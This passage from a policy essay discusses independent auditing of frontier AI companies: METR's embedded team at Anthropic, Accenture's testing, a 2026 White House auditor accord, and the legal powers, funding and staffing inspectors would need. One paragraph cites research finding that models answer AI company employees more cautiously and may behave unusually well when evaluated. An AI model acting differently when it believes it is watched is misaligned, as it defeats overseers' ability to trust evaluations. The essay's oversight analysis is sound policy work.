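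METR has criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

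An evaluator with this access could probably check many deployment claims in an afternoon. She could look up which weights the servers had loaded, compare their hash with that of the tested model, and ask an engineer whether filter F was on. These checks would be a good way to catch honest mistakes, but weaker evidence against deception, because she would be reading the company's own records on the company's own laptop.

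### Accenture and the White House accord

Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Testing safeguards comes close to checking a claim about configuration, provided the testers' requests go through the same filters as customers' requests. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes pooled or government money would be better, but will pay for the work directly because, it says, neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, so it has a second commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report findings.

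Six companies have since committed to hiring outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

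The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will start work up to a month before the companies must set the standards, which the companies will write themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules without learning whether those rules require the deployed model to match the tested one.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | White House accord |
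|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors; AI companies supply free use of their models | Anthropic | Presumably each company |
| Who sets the scope? | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Accenture and Anthropic; details still open | Not specified in the published deadlines |
| Who may publish? | METR, subject to redactions | No settled rules | Not specified in the published deadlines |
| Does anyone check running systems? | METR could, but has concentrated on risk | Possibly, when testing safeguards | Not required by the published deadlines |

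The evaluation industry has the beginnings of a common standard. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It bars payment that depends on an audit's results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they are evaluating.

### Powers that a contract can't supply

Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors whom banking regulators place inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. This is Gyges's strongest argument. A bank can't dismiss its government inspectors for finding something embarrassing. If METR found filter F switched off and the operator ended the agreement the next day, METR might be able to publish the finding, but it couldn't learn how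 long F had been off.

An inspector who could verify deployment claims without the operator's consent would need six legal powers.

**Record-keeping.** The operator should have to keep a dated record of which weights and configurations it ran, and a log of requests whose hashes it commits to in advance. If an inspector comes every 90 days and the operator deletes its logs after 30 days, she cannot examine two-thirds of the traffic. Keeping every conversation for years would endanger customers' privacy, so the law could require long storage only for the hashes and the record of weights and configurations. It could also let the inspector choose which conversations to preserve before the operator deletes them.

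**Notice of changes.** The operator should tell the regulator before it replaces anything named in an approved claim, or soon afterwards in an emergency. Requiring a report of every change would produce more reports than the regulator could handle, given how often Ristea and Mavroudis saw the version marker change under a single name. The operator could instead report only changes that take the system outside the list of permitted settings.

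The inspector needs the right to choose log entries at random and to send requests from accounts the operator doesn't know about. The law should protect such accounts if the operator's terms of service forbid them. Real traffic is also preferable to tests that an embedded evaluator runs at her desk, because a model might behave unusually well for an evaluator on a company laptop even if the operator did nothing to cause it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the non-profit Transluce, which found that models respond differently depending on who they believe the user is. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously.

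Inspectors should be able to enter data centers at short notice, including those where the operator rents chips. They also need records from server makers, cloud providers and electricity companies. A private auditor can only ask these companies for help, because its contract with the operator doesn't bind them. Even under a national law, inspectors can't enter a data center in another country without that country's cooperation.

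**Whistleblower protection** should cover contractors and any employee who knows that a statement is false. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for people who reveal undeclared computing. If three employees know about a deception and official checks have a 5% chance of exposing it, raising each employee's chance of reporting it from 2% to 10% would raise the total chance of exposure from 11% to 31%.

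**Penalties for obstruction.** An operator will refuse an inspection if it expects the inspection to cost more than the penalty for refusing. If the inspection would expose a false statement and cost the operator a $1 million fine and $50 million in lost business, a $1 million fine for refusing won't persuade it to let the inspector in. EU law at least doesn't punish refusal less than lying. A daily fine, or suspending the licence until the inspector gets in, would be more effective. Operators will sometimes have good reasons to object, so Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly.

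### Can auditors stay independent?

Paying an auditor gives a company influence over her even when her fee doesn't depend on the result, because she may want the company to hire her again. Brundage and colleagues note that in other professions, a single client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. Staying below that share could be hard in AI because there are so few clients. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that avoid this dependence. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to have hired auditors themselves by the same date.

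METR avoids the problem of fees. It says it is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, and it can't do its work without their permission.

Friendships can also compromise an auditor. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as warning that embedded auditors go to staff drinks and come to see employees as friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

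The published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR hasn't been captured so far. Still, outsiders see only the criticism METR chose to publish, and METR has acknowledged holding back some unflattering remarks. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping auditors out of the building would make them worse at their job. A better remedy would be to rotate auditors between companies and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. For deployment claims, the checks offer some protection, because an auditor's feelings about the staff won't affect whether two hashes match.

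It is easier to make auditors financially independent of operators than to prevent friendships between them. Suppose a regulator charged every operator 0.05% of its annual revenue and used the money to appoint auditors. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $5 million a year, about the price of a level 3 audit, and one with $500 million would pay $250,000. Operators would still fund the audits, but none of them could choose its auditor or threaten to stop paying.

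### Leaks, costs and false reassurance

Each outsider with access to an operator's secrets is another person a thief could target. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR (2026) says it already divided confidential information into six levels, with the most sensitive open to only a few people.

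The safest approach is for the auditor never to hold the weights. She can work in a secure room at the operator's site and take away only her results, so a thief would gain little by breaking into her own computers. Brundage and colleagues add that the operator shouldn't be able to watch her tests, since it could learn how to pass the next ones. Software can provide similar protection for both sides. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on secure NVIDIA chips, but only with small systems that customers don't use.

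Cost is a serious objection for small companies. A $1 million level 2 audit is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but 20% for a hosting company with $5 million. Requiring it of everyone could drive out small hosts and leave customers with less choice. But most small hosts serve open models, which outsiders can test for a few cents. A regulator could rely on those tests for small hosts and require the full audit only of operators whose systems could do great harm.

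Even a competent audit can make people overconfident. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who examines a company's best-known system and finds it well controlled, while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The report is accurate, but readers may assume it applies to the whole company. Reports also go out of date. METR's review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July but appeared 113 days later. Every report should therefore state its assurance level, which systems it covered and when the auditor last checked them.

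In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. This is a good reason to be cautious about certifying that a model is safe, but it applies less to deployment claims, since "filter F is running" is either true or false once the parties have defined F. However, the public might hear that auditors had verified a deployment and wrongly conclude that they had found it safe.

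### Too few auditors

Putting six people in each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people, while METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Chiodo argues for an even higher standard, with a counterpart on the audit team for every role in the development team. Evaluators need skill as well as access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important too.

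Checking deployment claims probably requires more common skills than judging whether a model might escape human control. Security engineers and data center technicians already know how to compare hashes, examine change records and count servers. Once experts have written the procedures, people from accounting and security firms could carry out much of the work, and software could do some of it continuously.

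Accreditation would help customers and regulators identify competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with separate approval for specialities. Initial requirements that are too strict would worsen the shortage of auditors, while lax ones would give official approval to poor work. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

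Such an overseer would be particularly useful where an operator redacts the evidence. It could read the full version of a report like METR's November assessment and tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusions, so readers would no longer depend on one evaluator's judgment. This works only if the law gives the overseer the unredacted report. Illinois's law doesn't give it even to the state's own officials.

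### Private auditors or a state inspectorate?

A state inspectorate could hold all six legal powers. It wouldn't depend on the operator's goodwill or fees, and it could compare the operator's account with records from chip makers and electricity companies. It could also impose a fine or suspend a licence based on what it found.

Governments often struggle to do this kind of work well, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring-software law showed. An inspectorate would have to compete for engineers with companies that can pay far more. It may also face political pressure, for instance to go easy on a company whose models the government uses or sees as important to national power. If there is only one inspectorate, there may be nobody else who can catch its mistakes.

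Private auditors can hire faster and pay better than a government body, and several of them can try different methods on the same system. METR had staff inside Anthropic about a month after the company's chief executive proposed the idea in September 2026, whereas a new government body would probably take years to set up. But private auditors can see only what the operator agrees to show them, and they can lose access when it matters most.

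Combining a state inspectorate with private auditors would keep most of the advantages of both. The state would hold the legal powers, collect the levy and choose an accredited private auditor for each operator. The auditor would do the technical work under the inspectorate's authority and give it a full report. European law already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and METR has a contract to give the EU's AI Office technical advice.

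This needn't be expensive. At $500,000 per person a year, a team of six for each of the six companies would cost $18 million a year, or 4% of the budget proposed for the agency that enforces American export controls. The inspectorate would also need enough engineers of its own to repeat a random share of the auditors' checks, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the auditors' word much as regulators now rely on the operators'.
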